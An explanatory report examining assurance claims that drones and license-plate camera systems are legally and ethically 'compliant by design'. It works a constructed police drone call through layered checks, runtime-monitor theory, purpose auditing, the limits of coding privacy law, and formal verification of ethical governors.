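# Legal and ethical compliance by design in autonomous surveillance systems: assurance claims and their limits

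## What is claimed, and how a layered compliance check works

Compliance by design means building legal or ethical limits into a system so that it will not or cannot perform the actions they forbid. A lift that will not move while its doors are open is an everyday mechanical example. In surveillance, the systems are drones and camera networks, and the limits come from privacy law, aviation law and any ethical code the operator has adopted. The usual mechanism is a layered feasibility check, in which a proposed action must pass physical, airspace, legal and ethical tests in sequence before the system carries it out.

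Makers and researchers then make assurance claims about the result. An assurance claim is a statement, offered for others to rely on, that a system has a given property in stated conditions. The people relying on these claims are mostly city councils, police chiefs and judges. Few of them can inspect the software, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

### How vendors and researchers word it

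Flock Safety, a US company, sells police forces cameras that read number plates and a network for searching the results. *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026) describes the company's technology as having "built-in compliance safeguards". The company sets retention periods to each state's legal maximum and restricts sharing where a state forbids it. It keeps audit logs, records of who used the system, when, and for what stated reason. It also runs search filters in states that restrict the use of plate data for immigration or reproductive-health investigations. At least eight states have both filters, and another eight plus Washington, D.C. have the reproductive-health filter.

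Flock's claims are more cautiously worded in the body of its post than in the headline. Flock designed the filters to keep an agency's cameras out of searches that "indicate" a forbidden purpose, and it says the safeguards "help agencies comply". The company never writes in the post that an agency cannot break the law with its product, though a hurried reader could easily get that impression.

Engineering papers tend to call for more. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Air-Ground Sensing, Communication, Computing, Storage, and Intelligence for Low-Altitude Economy*, want no-fly zones, privacy rules and airspace limits written as machine-interpretable constraints. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *UAVs Meet Agentic AI*, propose that drones reject commands that breach preset ethical boundaries, and concede that certification is underdeveloped. Both papers are agenda-setting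 surveys, so they are evidence of the field's goals rather than its current capabilities.

Some papers do claim guarantees, but usually for something much narrower than legal and ethical compliance as a whole. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system built on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A detector finds people and objects in each frame, the software discards the frame, and a small language model on the same device turns the remaining labels into a one- or two-sentence alert. Only that text leaves the device. The paper claims that "the privacy guarantee is enforced structurally rather than by policy", since no pixels exist at the point of transmission.

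The design is sensible, but its guarantee covers only data minimisation, one of several principles in European privacy law. It does not cover whether anyone had a lawful reason to point the camera at that spot. The evaluation reports speed, memory use and sample alerts, but no attempt to extract a frame from the device. The paper's demonstration also shows a live video feed beside the event log, so frames seem to remain available after the detection step, at least in that set-up.

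In work on drones, *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) presents a planner "guaranteed to produce plans that are correct and executable", and *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) starts from the premise that autonomous agents among people must be "provably compliant with complex regulations". Neither paper claims to guarantee lawful and ethical conduct in general, and it is hard to find a published drone system that comes with such a guarantee.

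### The law a check has to encode

European law imposes a duty of data protection "by design", but the duty is weaker than the phrase suggests. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Data protection by design and by default*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures. In deciding what is appropriate, the controller may weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Article 20 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel EU law for police, has the same title and nearly the same wording. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, calls the GDPR duty qualified and expects flaws in it to limit its effect on how people build systems.

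The duty falls on the police force that flies the drone, regardless of what the manufacturer claims. A force can fully meet this duty and still fly a drone unlawfully, because the duty concerns the measures taken, not the outcome of each use. Under Article 25(3), even an approved certificate is only one element in demonstrating compliance.

The measures serve principles such as data minimisation and purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. These principles rest on a test of necessity and proportionality: a legitimate aim must require the measure, nothing less intrusive would do, and the benefit must justify the intrusion. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) / Drones*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies the test by telling organisations to consider whether they genuinely need a drone, to carry out an impact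 assessment first, and to avoid continuous recording unless they can strongly justify it. The ICO is particularly concerned about "collateral intrusion", the filming of people who are not the target. "Necessary" and "proportionate" are open-textured legal standards, meaning that applying them requires judgment in each case.

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police generally need a warrant to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, with exceptions such as emergencies. State statutes add rules that are often much easier to code, such as how many days an agency may store license plate data or whether it may share the data with federal agencies.

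Airspace law adds separate requirements. Many civil small-drone flights in the US come under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules, and Vision Systems Design's *Smart Surveillance* notes that flights in controlled airspace, beyond the pilot's sight or under the rules for public aircraft may need further authorisation or waivers. Drones must also broadcast their identity and location, a requirement known as Remote ID. For Europe, *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) cites Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 and sets identification and traffic-coordination rules for designated airspace. A check that encodes the EU's aviation rules may include rules that do not bind the police. *Privacy's sky-high battle* reports that those regulations cover police drones only where a member state opts in, and its authors knew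 of no state that had. They also found that the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, focused more on market risks than on duties for police.

### A burglary call, layer by layer

In this constructed example, a police department in a US city runs a drone-as-first-responder programme, which sends a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. At 9:12 p.m. a caller reports someone climbing the back fence of a house on Alder Street. The dispatch software proposes to launch a drone from the station roof 2.1 km away, film the rear gardens with a zoom and thermal camera, stream the video to officers and keep the recording for 30 days. The direct route passes near a hospital helipad and a park where several hundred people are holding a vigil for a man who died in police custody.

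The check sits between that proposal and the motors. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), such a layer can allow an action, interrupt it, roll it back, refer it to a person and log it. The general term for this is runtime enforcement, in which software watches a running system and blocks or changes actions that break a rule.

| Layer | Inputs | Rule applied | Possible outputs | Who supplies the data |
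|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Distance, wind, battery, time on scene | Mission must fit within usable flight time | Fly, shorten, refuse | Onboard sensors, weather service, manufacturer |
| Airspace | Route, height, time, closed zones, permissions | Path avoids closed zones and respects height limits | Clear, reroute, await permission, refuse | Aviation authority and its service suppliers |
| Legal | Stated purpose, place, sensors, retention, recipients | Retention and sharing limits; warrant or exception; necessity and proportionality | Allow, restrict the camera, refer, refuse | Call-taker, police lawyers, vendor's legal staff |
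| Ethical | People and places affected | Listed prohibitions, then harms to keep low | Allow, alter the plan, refer, refuse | Drone's owner or the department |
| Human decision | Earlier results, with doubts and reasons | Threshold for referral | Approve, amend, refuse, no answer | Duty supervisor |

**Can it fly there?** The drone cruises at 15 metres per second and can stay up for 25 minutes, but the department holds a fifth of that in reserve, leaving 20 minutes. With a headwind of 8 metres per second, the flight out takes 300 seconds, and with the same wind behind it, the flight home takes 91. Twelve minutes over the house bring the total to 18.5 minutes, so the flight passes this layer. In a wind of 10 metres per second the total would be 20.4 minutes and the flight would fail, so the result depends on the wind reading. A pass establishes only that the drone can reach the house. *ARC*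 (2026), a governance proposal for robots, criticises people in the industry for routinely mistaking capability for permission.

**Is the airspace open?** This layer is mostly geometry. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026) represents each no-fly zone as a polygon and tests points along the drone's path. At each point, it adds up the signed angles subtended by the polygon's sides. The sum is a full turn if the point is inside the zone and zero if it is outside. *PEACE* (2026) applies a simpler test to the motion commands that a language model, acting as flight planner, sends to the autopilot. Each command must stay within an altitude band and a geofence, which is a software boundary the drone may not cross. If the height is outside the band, the system changes it to the nearest allowed height and the flight continues. If the command breaches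 the geofence, the system aborts it and returns an error for replanning. An engineer can verify this test without knowing anything about the language model because the test is purely geometric.

Maps go out of date and position estimates drift, so some designs output a probability of compliance. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertain map data with rules written as logic to compute, for each location, the probability that a drone there satisfies the rules. Someone must still set the minimum probability at which a drone may fly, and choosing 0.95 over 0.999 is a policy decision, even when it looks like a configuration setting.

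*Privaros* (2020), a design for delivery drones modelled on India's system, describes where the data come from. Campuses and neighbourhoods upload their privacy policies to the aviation authority, the operator declares a flight path, and the authority's server checks the path against no-fly zones. The drone receives a digitally signed permission along with the policies for its route, and it may take off only after validating the signature. In the US, according to *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025), the FAA envisions a network of service suppliers for flight planning and tracking. Expectations have changed quickly since the EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, suggested that manufacturers include maps of permitted areas in the packaging.

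On Alder Street, a helicopter is due at the hospital. The layer rejects the direct line and returns a route 400 metres longer.

**Is this collection lawful?** The layer can answer part of this question by looking up rules. If the state caps storage at 21 days, the layer cuts the proposed 30 days to 21, and if the state bars sharing with federal agencies, it removes them from the list of recipients. A lookup table can't settle whether a thermal view of the neighbours' houses amounts to a search, or whether a figure on a fence counts as an emergency.

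Designers can reduce the compliance problem by collecting less data. The ICO suggests buying drones that have a restricted field of vision or record only above a certain height. The drone in the constructed example keeps its camera off until it reaches the block, then masks every garden except the caller's and the two beside it. The IEEE Computer Society describes another architecture, in which anyone with legal title to a property can set privacy preferences that the drone takes as input, even when a police officer is the operator.

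In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) study necessity by removing varying amounts of identifying detail from video. They run each version through one model that detects anomalies and another used to infer private attributes, then look for the settings where any further gain in privacy would reduce detection. This rules out wasteful settings, but several efficient ones remain, and the trade-off curve does not show which of them a court would call strictly necessary.

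Everything in this layer also depends on the code the call-taker typed. If that code is "burglary in progress", the check passes whether or not a burglary is taking place.

**Is it acceptable?** *CineWild* (2025), a drone system for filming wildlife, has a typical design. Hard constraints keep the drone out of zones where its nearness or visibility would disturb the animals too much, and soft objectives favour smooth, distant flight elsewhere. An ethical governor is a separate component that checks planned actions against ethical constraints before they are carried out. Its rules may take the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) form "when X then Y unless Z". The department's rule might be "when the route crosses a public gathering, then go around it, unless the supervisor has recorded a threat to life there". Under this rule, the drone goes around the vigil, which adds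 300 metres to its route.

The detour lengthens the route to 2.8 km. At the same wind, the mission now takes 20.7 minutes, which is more than the battery allows. Software that ran each layer once, in order, would still launch the drone, which would then use part of its battery reserve on the way home. The physical layer therefore has to run again, and the planner cuts the time over the house to eleven minutes.

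Other designers use a language model for the ethical layer. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a search-and-rescue system with ten stages. The sixth stage takes the clue found and the plan it prompted, retrieves guidance, and returns a list of ethical, regulatory and safety concerns, such as a flight into prohibited airspace that needs immediate authorisation. The paper acknowledges that a language model's answers can be inconsistent. When asked twice whether a blue bicycle mattered in the search for a cyclist on a red one, a model answered yes once and no once.

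A system can be lawful but unethical, or the reverse. Filming the vigil from above may well be legal in this state, but many of the people below would still call it intimidation. A drone that enters closed airspace to find someone bleeding to death may be doing the right thing while breaking the law. *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria and colleagues, 2025), a paper about cars, gives a case that is probably far more common, in which obtaining a user's consent can satisfy the GDPR while leaving the system as intrusive as before. Courts settle what a statute means, but an ethical layer contains whatever its author put there. *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones*, which describes a 2017 drone-fleet design, explicitly leaves the ethical principles to the drone's owner. Nobody outside the company can test a maker's claim of "ethical compliance" until the maker publishes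 its list of ethical principles.

*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) recommends human approval when safety, privacy or regulation is at stake, which for a police drone is nearly every flight. CAIRN has a stage that drafts tasks for people, such as approving entry into prohibited airspace, followed by a go/no-go decision. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) is stricter, with standing instructions that forbid the model to give any legal determinations or approvals. But Clarke (2014), in *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors*, worried about operators who adopt a device's decision more or less automatically, and a supervisor with twenty seconds and four green ticks on the screen would struggle to do anything else. The designer must also decide what the drone does when nobody answers, because if it launches anyway,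 there is no human layer in practice.

The five layers can fail together, because one fault or false input can defeat several checks at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose the call-taker enters Alder Court instead of Alder Street. All five layers then check the wrong address and pass the flight: the battery has enough charge, the airspace is open, the masked camera covers three gardens, the route avoids the vigil, and the supervisor approves. As a result, the drone films the wrong family.

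### Three claims under one name

"The system is compliant by design" can mean that the check works as specified, that the specification matches the law, or that the deployed system and its users obey the law. These claims need different evidence, but people often conflate them.

S is the set of actions the specification permits, and L is the set of lawful actions. The first claim is that every action the check lets through is in S. The second is that every action in S is also in L. If both hold, every action the check lets through on true inputs is lawful. The third claim is that everything the system and its users do is in L. This does not follow from the first two, because people can give the check false inputs, launch by hand, or misuse the footage afterwards. An assurance case is a structured argument with evidence and stated assumptions, and it has to cover whichever of these claims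 the maker asserts. A defeater is a reason or finding that would make a step in that argument fail.

The guaranteed planner in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* belongs with the first claim. It produces a plan only if it can find one that satisfies its constraints. In its five simulated tasks, these included not flying to obstructed points and not spraying the same garden bed twice, and a plan is "correct" if it follows such rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), which covers office software, states the limit of its guarantee unusually clearly. Its architecture guarantees "*structural* compliance, not semantic correctness of individual judgments". Such a design can make it impossible to skip a supervisor's approval, but it can't ensure that the supervisor was right to approve.

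The specifications behind the second claim turn out to be thin. In *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2025), the requirement labelled "compliance" amounts to slowing near restricted zones. The polygon test reasonably treats a drone as illegal if it crosses a no-fly zone, but a drone can stay outside every polygon, fly at a compliant speed, and still film through a bedroom window. The law also changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each AI agent to a machine-evaluated legal instrument that applies statutes and rulings as they stand when the agent acts. It lists a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among its open questions, so there is not yet evidence that the architecture works. A specification can also be too strict. A check that blocks every flight would satisfy the first two claims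 but would not help the caller on Alder Street.

The third claim depends on assumptions about people and hardware. *Privadome* (2022) offers citizens proof that a drone used only sanitised camera data, but it assumes trusted hardware and addresses what it calls "well-intentioned drones". Flock Safety's filters act on searches that indicate a forbidden purpose, but an officer can type "investigation", which gives little indication of the purpose. How often this happens can be determined only from search logs.

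The constructed case has the same gap. Nine days after the flight, within the 21-day limit, an agency in another state requests the Alder Street recording. It gives "theft" as the reason, but it actually wants to know the immigration status of a neighbour who appears at the edge of the frame. Purpose limitation or a state sharing law may forbid the transfer. The pre-flight check ended before the drone took off, so the outcome now depends on a clerk and the reason entered in a text field.

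## Which legal and ethical rules a machine can enforce

Software can stop a drone at a boundary far more easily than it can stop a clerk from releasing a recording to someone who wants it for an improper purpose. This difference comes mostly from the rules themselves, so better engineering would reduce it only a little.

### What a monitor can stop

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied runtime enforcement by monitors that halt a program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most access controls in operating systems. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far. It has no information about the future, or about the other runs that the program might have taken. Schneider showed that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties: rules whose violation shows at a definite moment. (The word "safety" has nothing to do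 with injury here.)

The definition has three parts. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other runs. Any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the breach. In symbols, if a run *s* breaks the rule, there is some number *i* such that every run starting with the first *i* steps of *s* breaks it too.

Many sensible privacy rules fail this test. "Delete the recording eventually" fails because the police could still delete a file tomorrow, however long they have kept it. "The released video must reveal nothing about the neighbours" fails because checking it requires comparing the video from the actual run with the video from a run in which the neighbours were elsewhere. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all outgoing messages once a program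 has read a file.

"Never cross this line" passes the test, and it is the best case for compliance by design. The monitor needs only the drone's position and the line. But a drone cannot stop instantly, so the monitor has to act early. Suppose the drone sent to Alder Street brakes at 3 metres per second squared, its software takes half a second to react, and its position may be wrong by 5 metres. At 15 metres per second in still air, it needs 37.5 metres to brake, 7.5 for the delay and 5 for the error, a total of 50 metres. With a wind of 8 metres per second behind it, its ground speed is 23 metres per second and it needs about 105 metres. In practice, the monitor enforces "start braking 105 metres from the line", which keeps the drone from crossing only while the wind stays below 8 metres per second.

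"Delete within seven days" is also a safety property, since the breach occurs the instant the seventh day ends. But a monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce it, because it can't halt time. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. Basin and co-authors (2012) refine this result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock.

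A deletion rule needs software that actively erases files. If the limit is seven days, a scheduled job might erase each file on day five, which leaves two days to retry if a server is down. The job also has to reach every copy, including backups and any file that an officer exported to a laptop. A vendor can demonstrate deletion from its own servers, but it usually has no way to show that the copy on the laptop is gone.

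A rule such as "use only for this purpose" is much harder for a machine to enforce. Suppose two officers run the same search on the same number plate, one to find a burglar and the other to find out where a former partner now lives. The monitor observes the same steps in both cases, so it must allow both searches or stop both. Making the monitor faster or more secure would not solve this problem.

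Even for rules that pass the test, Schneider's result assumes that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor and that every relevant action reaches the monitor. A rule against sending footage therefore works only if the engineer has listed all the ways to send it, some of which may be deep in the system. The monitor also cannot stop an officer from photographing the screen with a phone, because that happens outside the system.

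Part of the result supports the layered feasibility check. Monitors that run together enforce all their rules at once, so a designer can build and verify each layer separately. This holds only if the layers veto plans without changing them. On Alder Street, the ethical layer rewrote a route that the physical layer had already approved, and the new route broke a battery rule.

### What it means to act for a purpose

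*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) addresses the question of what a purpose is. It observes that software systems usually treat purposes as atomic identifiers, meaning labels with no content that a computer could reason about.

In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. For example, a medical test that finds nothing was still for treatment if the doctor ordered it to reach a diagnosis. They took this work further in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012).

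They model the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores how well each action serves the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

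They also require that the plan contain no redundant action, meaning one the person could drop without losing anything. Requiring every action to be necessary would be too strict. For example, a doctor who must send a scan to one of two equally good specialists doesn't need to send it to either one in particular, but she sends it for diagnosis whichever she picks.

The main example is a doctor who X-rays a patient and can then send the image to a private practice he owns. He is allowed to send it for treatment but not for profit. In the model, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. When it isn't, the practice's own test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points.

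Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it anyway, which only delayed the diagnosis. If each step of delay reduces the plan's value by 5%, an illustrative figure, the value drops from 11.4 points to 10.8. Nobody planning only for treatment would do that, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, a good doctor would send it, but so would a doctor who wanted the fee. Whether sending it was lawful then depends on the doctor's plan, which the log does not record.

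An audit of an "only for" rule can therefore prove a violation, but Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically impossible". An audit of a "not for" rule can prove compliance but not a violation. The auditor knows that the person obeyed if no sensible plan for the forbidden purpose would include the logged action, and otherwise can prove nothing either way. State bans on using plate data for immigration enforcement are "not for" rules, so in principle an auditor could clear some searches. A search for a stolen lorry minutes after the theft might qualify, but a search for a particular neighbour's car would not, because it could be part of many plans, including one for immigration enforcement.

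The method depends on the auditor correctly modeling the person's options and on the person planning well. An officer who runs a pointless search out of confusion will look guilty. The paper also acknowledges that its definition has difficulty with people who act from two motives at once.

### A typed reason is testimony

Software cannot observe an officer's plan, so most systems have the officer type a reason or pick one from a menu, then compare it with a list. Tschantz and colleagues describe earlier research as presuming that an "oracle" labels actions with their purposes. In a police department, the officer whose conduct is in question supplies that label.

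A user's stated reason is a claim about their own intentions. The software can establish that someone using a certain account chose "burglary" at 10:04, but not that burglary was the reason. A menu prevents vague entries such as "investigation", but it also shows dishonest users which answers the system will accept.

The software can corroborate a stated purpose by requiring a case number, then checking with the dispatch system that the case exists, that the officer is assigned to it, and that the camera and the hour fit. The 2015 framework also tests whether the user could achieve the stated purpose at all. A search "for trial evidence" would fail if the trial ended last year. These tests make lying harder and leave more evidence for an investigator to find, but an officer with a genuine burglary case on Alder Street can still use its number to run a neighbour's plate.

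*Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks the parts of a privacy policy that concern timing and leaves the parts about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

### Why lawyers doubt that privacy law can be coded

Even a machine with perfect knowledge of motives would have to apply words like "necessary" and "proportionate". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture and thought that all general rules have some of it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they never pictured. Somebody has to decide those cases when they come up. For a drone, the case might be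 whether a limit on "recording" covers a live stream that nobody saves.

In "Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded" (2014), Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued against reading the planned duty of privacy by design in EU data protection law as a requirement to build rule compliance into software. They expected more from changing the mindset of the people who develop and run the systems.

Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann build on that critique in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (2021). They point out that questions under European data protection law tend to have a "yes, but" answer: an organisation may process the data if it meets conditions whose weight depends on the context. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a previously sound conclusion. Programmers can code only the exceptions they have thought of, and two programmers may read the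 same statute differently. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues judged a complete formal version of the GDPR to be unachievable. Bygrave, in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, adds that Article 25 is unclear about methods and does not address engineers directly.

Software can still apply some of the simpler rules. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues worked with a prototype toy robot that photographs family rooms and recognises children. Children can consent to data processing at 15 in France and at 13 in Belgium, and a robot that can find its location can look up the right age.

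### Sorting actual rules

The table sorts eleven rules, most of which apply to police drones or license-plate cameras in the US or Europe. A system can check a rule directly if its own sensors and records are enough to determine whether the rule is met. It checks a proxy if it tests something that usually accompanies the relevant fact. The remaining rules require human judgment even when all the facts are known.

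| Rule | How a machine can check it | Fact it needs | Can it establish that fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 400 feet of the ground (Part 107, with an exception near structures) | Directly | Height above ground | Yes, within sensor and map error |
| Get permission for controlled airspace | Directly | Position, zone map, permission | Yes, if the map is current |
| Broadcast Remote ID | Directly | Whether the transmitter works | Mostly, by self-test |
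| Delete plate data by the state's deadline | Directly, on the vendor's servers | Age and place of every copy | Age yes, exported copies no |
| Keep the drone within the pilot's sight (Part 107, unless waived) | Proxy: distance and visibility | Whether the pilot can see it | No |
| Have a warrant where the law requires one | Proxy: a document with matching address and dates | Whether a valid warrant covers this flight | Partly, since its scope may need interpretation |
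| Do not share plate data with federal agencies (some states) | Proxy: the recipient's account | Who finally gets the data | First recipient only |
| Do not use plate data for immigration enforcement (some states) | Proxy: stated reason, case number | The searcher's plan | No |
| Enter without a warrant only in an emergency or under another exception | Judgment | What officers knew, and how urgent it was | Some of the facts |
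| Collect only what is necessary and proportionate | Judgment | Whether a less intrusive method would do, and what is at stake | Some of the facts |
| Reuse data only for a compatible purpose (GDPR) | Judgment | Both purposes, and how they relate | Only as people state them |

The first three rules mainly protect other aircraft and help authorities identify drones. Apart from the deletion deadline, the rules that protect people on the ground are all lower down. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that it has automated dozens of legal requirements, even if it leaves nearly all compliance with privacy law to its customers.

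### Replies to the lawyers, and what they cost

Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, agrees that legal norms need interpretation, but she still wants designers to build in the protections that law gives people, especially the ability to contest a decision. She rejects "legal by design", the translation of law into code that executes itself, as an oxymoron, because a law that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration and no longer law. The protections she wants require software that outsiders can test, perhaps through open source code, along with logs and default settings that impose procedural checks. On Alder Street, a neighbour could then find out which rule permitted the filming and challenge it.

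The oxymoron argument seems too strong for a deletion deadline, which few people want the police to be able to disobey. It is much more persuasive for proportionality. But protection through challenges comes late, after the drone has filmed the garden, and it depends on the neighbour finding out and somebody paying for the dispute. A system whose decisions people can challenge is still a good thing to sell, but its maker has to drop its boldest sales claim, that nobody can use the system unlawfully.

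Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose softcoding, which fits well with this. They would keep legal thresholds and rules in readable documents outside the program, which the device loads as it runs. If a court changes the law after a city has bought its drones, someone can edit the document without rebuilding the software. But whoever edits the document controls the check. Unless someone else controls the edits, a police department that can cut the retention period from 21 days to 14 can also raise it to 60.

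Another reply is to forbid more than the law does, which computer scientists call conservative approximation. Schneider's result supports this, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the real one. In the notation for the three compliance claims, the designer shrinks S, the set of permitted actions, until it lies inside L, the set of lawful ones. For example, adding a 105-metre braking margin around a closed circle with a radius of 500 metres enlarges the area that the drone must avoid by 46%. That may be acceptable for airspace.

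A rule that is certain to exclude every search made for a bad purpose would also exclude nearly every legitimate one, because someone else could run almost any lawful investigator's search for a bad reason. The best a designer can do is hold less data, so that a dishonest search finds less.

Refusing also fails where the law requires someone to act. Schneider's monitor can keep a shop from doing anything else once a customer has paid, but it can't make the shop deliver. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data held about them, normally within a month, so a system that refuses every request breaks that rule.

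The remaining option is to refer hard cases to a human. This makes sense for the last three rows of the table, because a trained person can weigh urgency against intrusion and give reasons that a court can examine, but the review takes time. If a regional plate network handles 2,000 searches a day and refers a tenth of them, at three minutes each, the reviewers need ten hours a day. The drone needs under seven minutes to reach Alder Street by the long route, and a three-minute legal review would lengthen the response by almost half while someone may be breaking in.

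A reviewer usually works from the same record as the software, so referral adds judgment but not necessarily facts. A supervisor can phone the officer and ask questions, which is better than relying on a menu selection, but the answers are still the officer's own account. The software also has to detect which cases are hard. Hart's difficult cases are the ones nobody foresaw, so the designer has probably not written a trigger for them. A flight with an ordinary code and no warnings will go through without review.

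### When people disagree about the rule itself

Engineers can test whether the drone obeys the Alder Street rule about flying around public gatherings, and with enough flights they can become confident that it does. These tests can't show whether an ethical rule like this one is right, and no court settles that question either.

Better sensors do little to settle whether a drone should have been at a vigil. Two people can agree on where it was, how many people attended and what the camera could resolve, and still disagree about that. Making a rule precise can hide this kind of disagreement in a number. In work on SLEEC rules for a care robot, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, leave the remaining ambiguities for the engineer to detect, while Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, turn "dressed"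 into a score with an example threshold of 0.8. Somebody had to choose that threshold, under which a score of 0.79 would count as undressed.

Hildebrandt distinguishes legal protection by design from "ethics by design" partly by the source of their values. Any design embeds values, whether or not the designer notices, but she wants the values in legal protection to come from fundamental rights, legislation and democratic participation. A city council could do something similar by publicly debating and voting on the drone rules. The vote would give the rules authority, and residents would know whom to hold responsible, though councils can adopt bad rules. A maker could then defensibly claim that its system enforces rule R, which the council adopted on a given date, but this claim is much weaker than "ethical by design".

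A check that can only veto actions also favours one side of many moral arguments. It can satisfy residents who want fewer flights, but not those who think the police have a duty to use drones to protect people. The sister of the man who died in custody may experience a police drone over his vigil as a threat, while a father in the same crowd may want it there in case someone drives a car into them. A department that programs the drone to detour around the vigil has sided with the sister, and a perfect test record for the software gives the father no reason to change his mind.

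## Formal proofs: what they guarantee and under which assumptions

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification in every case its model allows, not only on the flights that somebody has tested. Researchers have applied it to machine ethics for more than a decade. Their proofs are sound, but they usually prove less than a phrase like "verifiably ethical" suggests.

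### From Arkin's governor to a robot on a grid

The ethical governor, the component that vets a system's plans, began as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for uncrewed military aircraft. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) credits Arkin with the idea but verifies a different governor, which Winfield and co-workers had designed for small robots.

Winfield's governor, called a consequence engine, simulates every action open to the robot and scores the outcomes. In the design, safety scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot continues its task. Otherwise it takes the action that is safest for the human, which may mean colliding with them to divert them from the hole. Winfield's team tested this with other robots playing the humans. With one "human", the robot succeeded every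 time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and her co-authors then rewrote the engine in a form suited to model checking, in which an engineer describes a system as a set of states, a starting state, and the steps that lead from one state to another. A program called a model checker checks whether any state reachable from the start breaks the rule. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it checks every reachable state without finding one, the rule holds throughout the model.

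In a constructed example, a drone's permission to enter a closed zone can be absent, pending or granted. The drone can be on its roof, on its way or inside the zone, and its battery can be fine or low, which makes 18 combinations. The rule is that the drone must never be in the zone without permission, but the software checks permission only at take-off, and the authority can withdraw it later. The model checker finds the failure, in which permission is granted, the drone takes off, the authority withdraws permission and the drone enters the zone. A tester who didn't think of withdrawing permission in mid-flight would have missed it.

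Ten more yes-or-no facts would increase the 18 combinations to 18,432, and a real drone has an unlimited number of possible positions. Engineers therefore simplify. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), a case study on a drone, explains that a simulation is close to the real implementation but can never test every case, while model checking covers every case in a finite representation. Dennis and her co-authors used the AJPF tool, which explores the executions of the agent's program itself, so there is no separate model of the program to get wrong. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF for this reason. Even with AJPF, the program's surroundings have to be simplified.

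In this case the model of the surroundings was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each human had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's store of facts.

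They also calculated that one of the two humans would fall in 71.9% of the time and the other never would. These figures are very different from those for the physical robots, which the paper attributes mainly to the crudeness of the grid.

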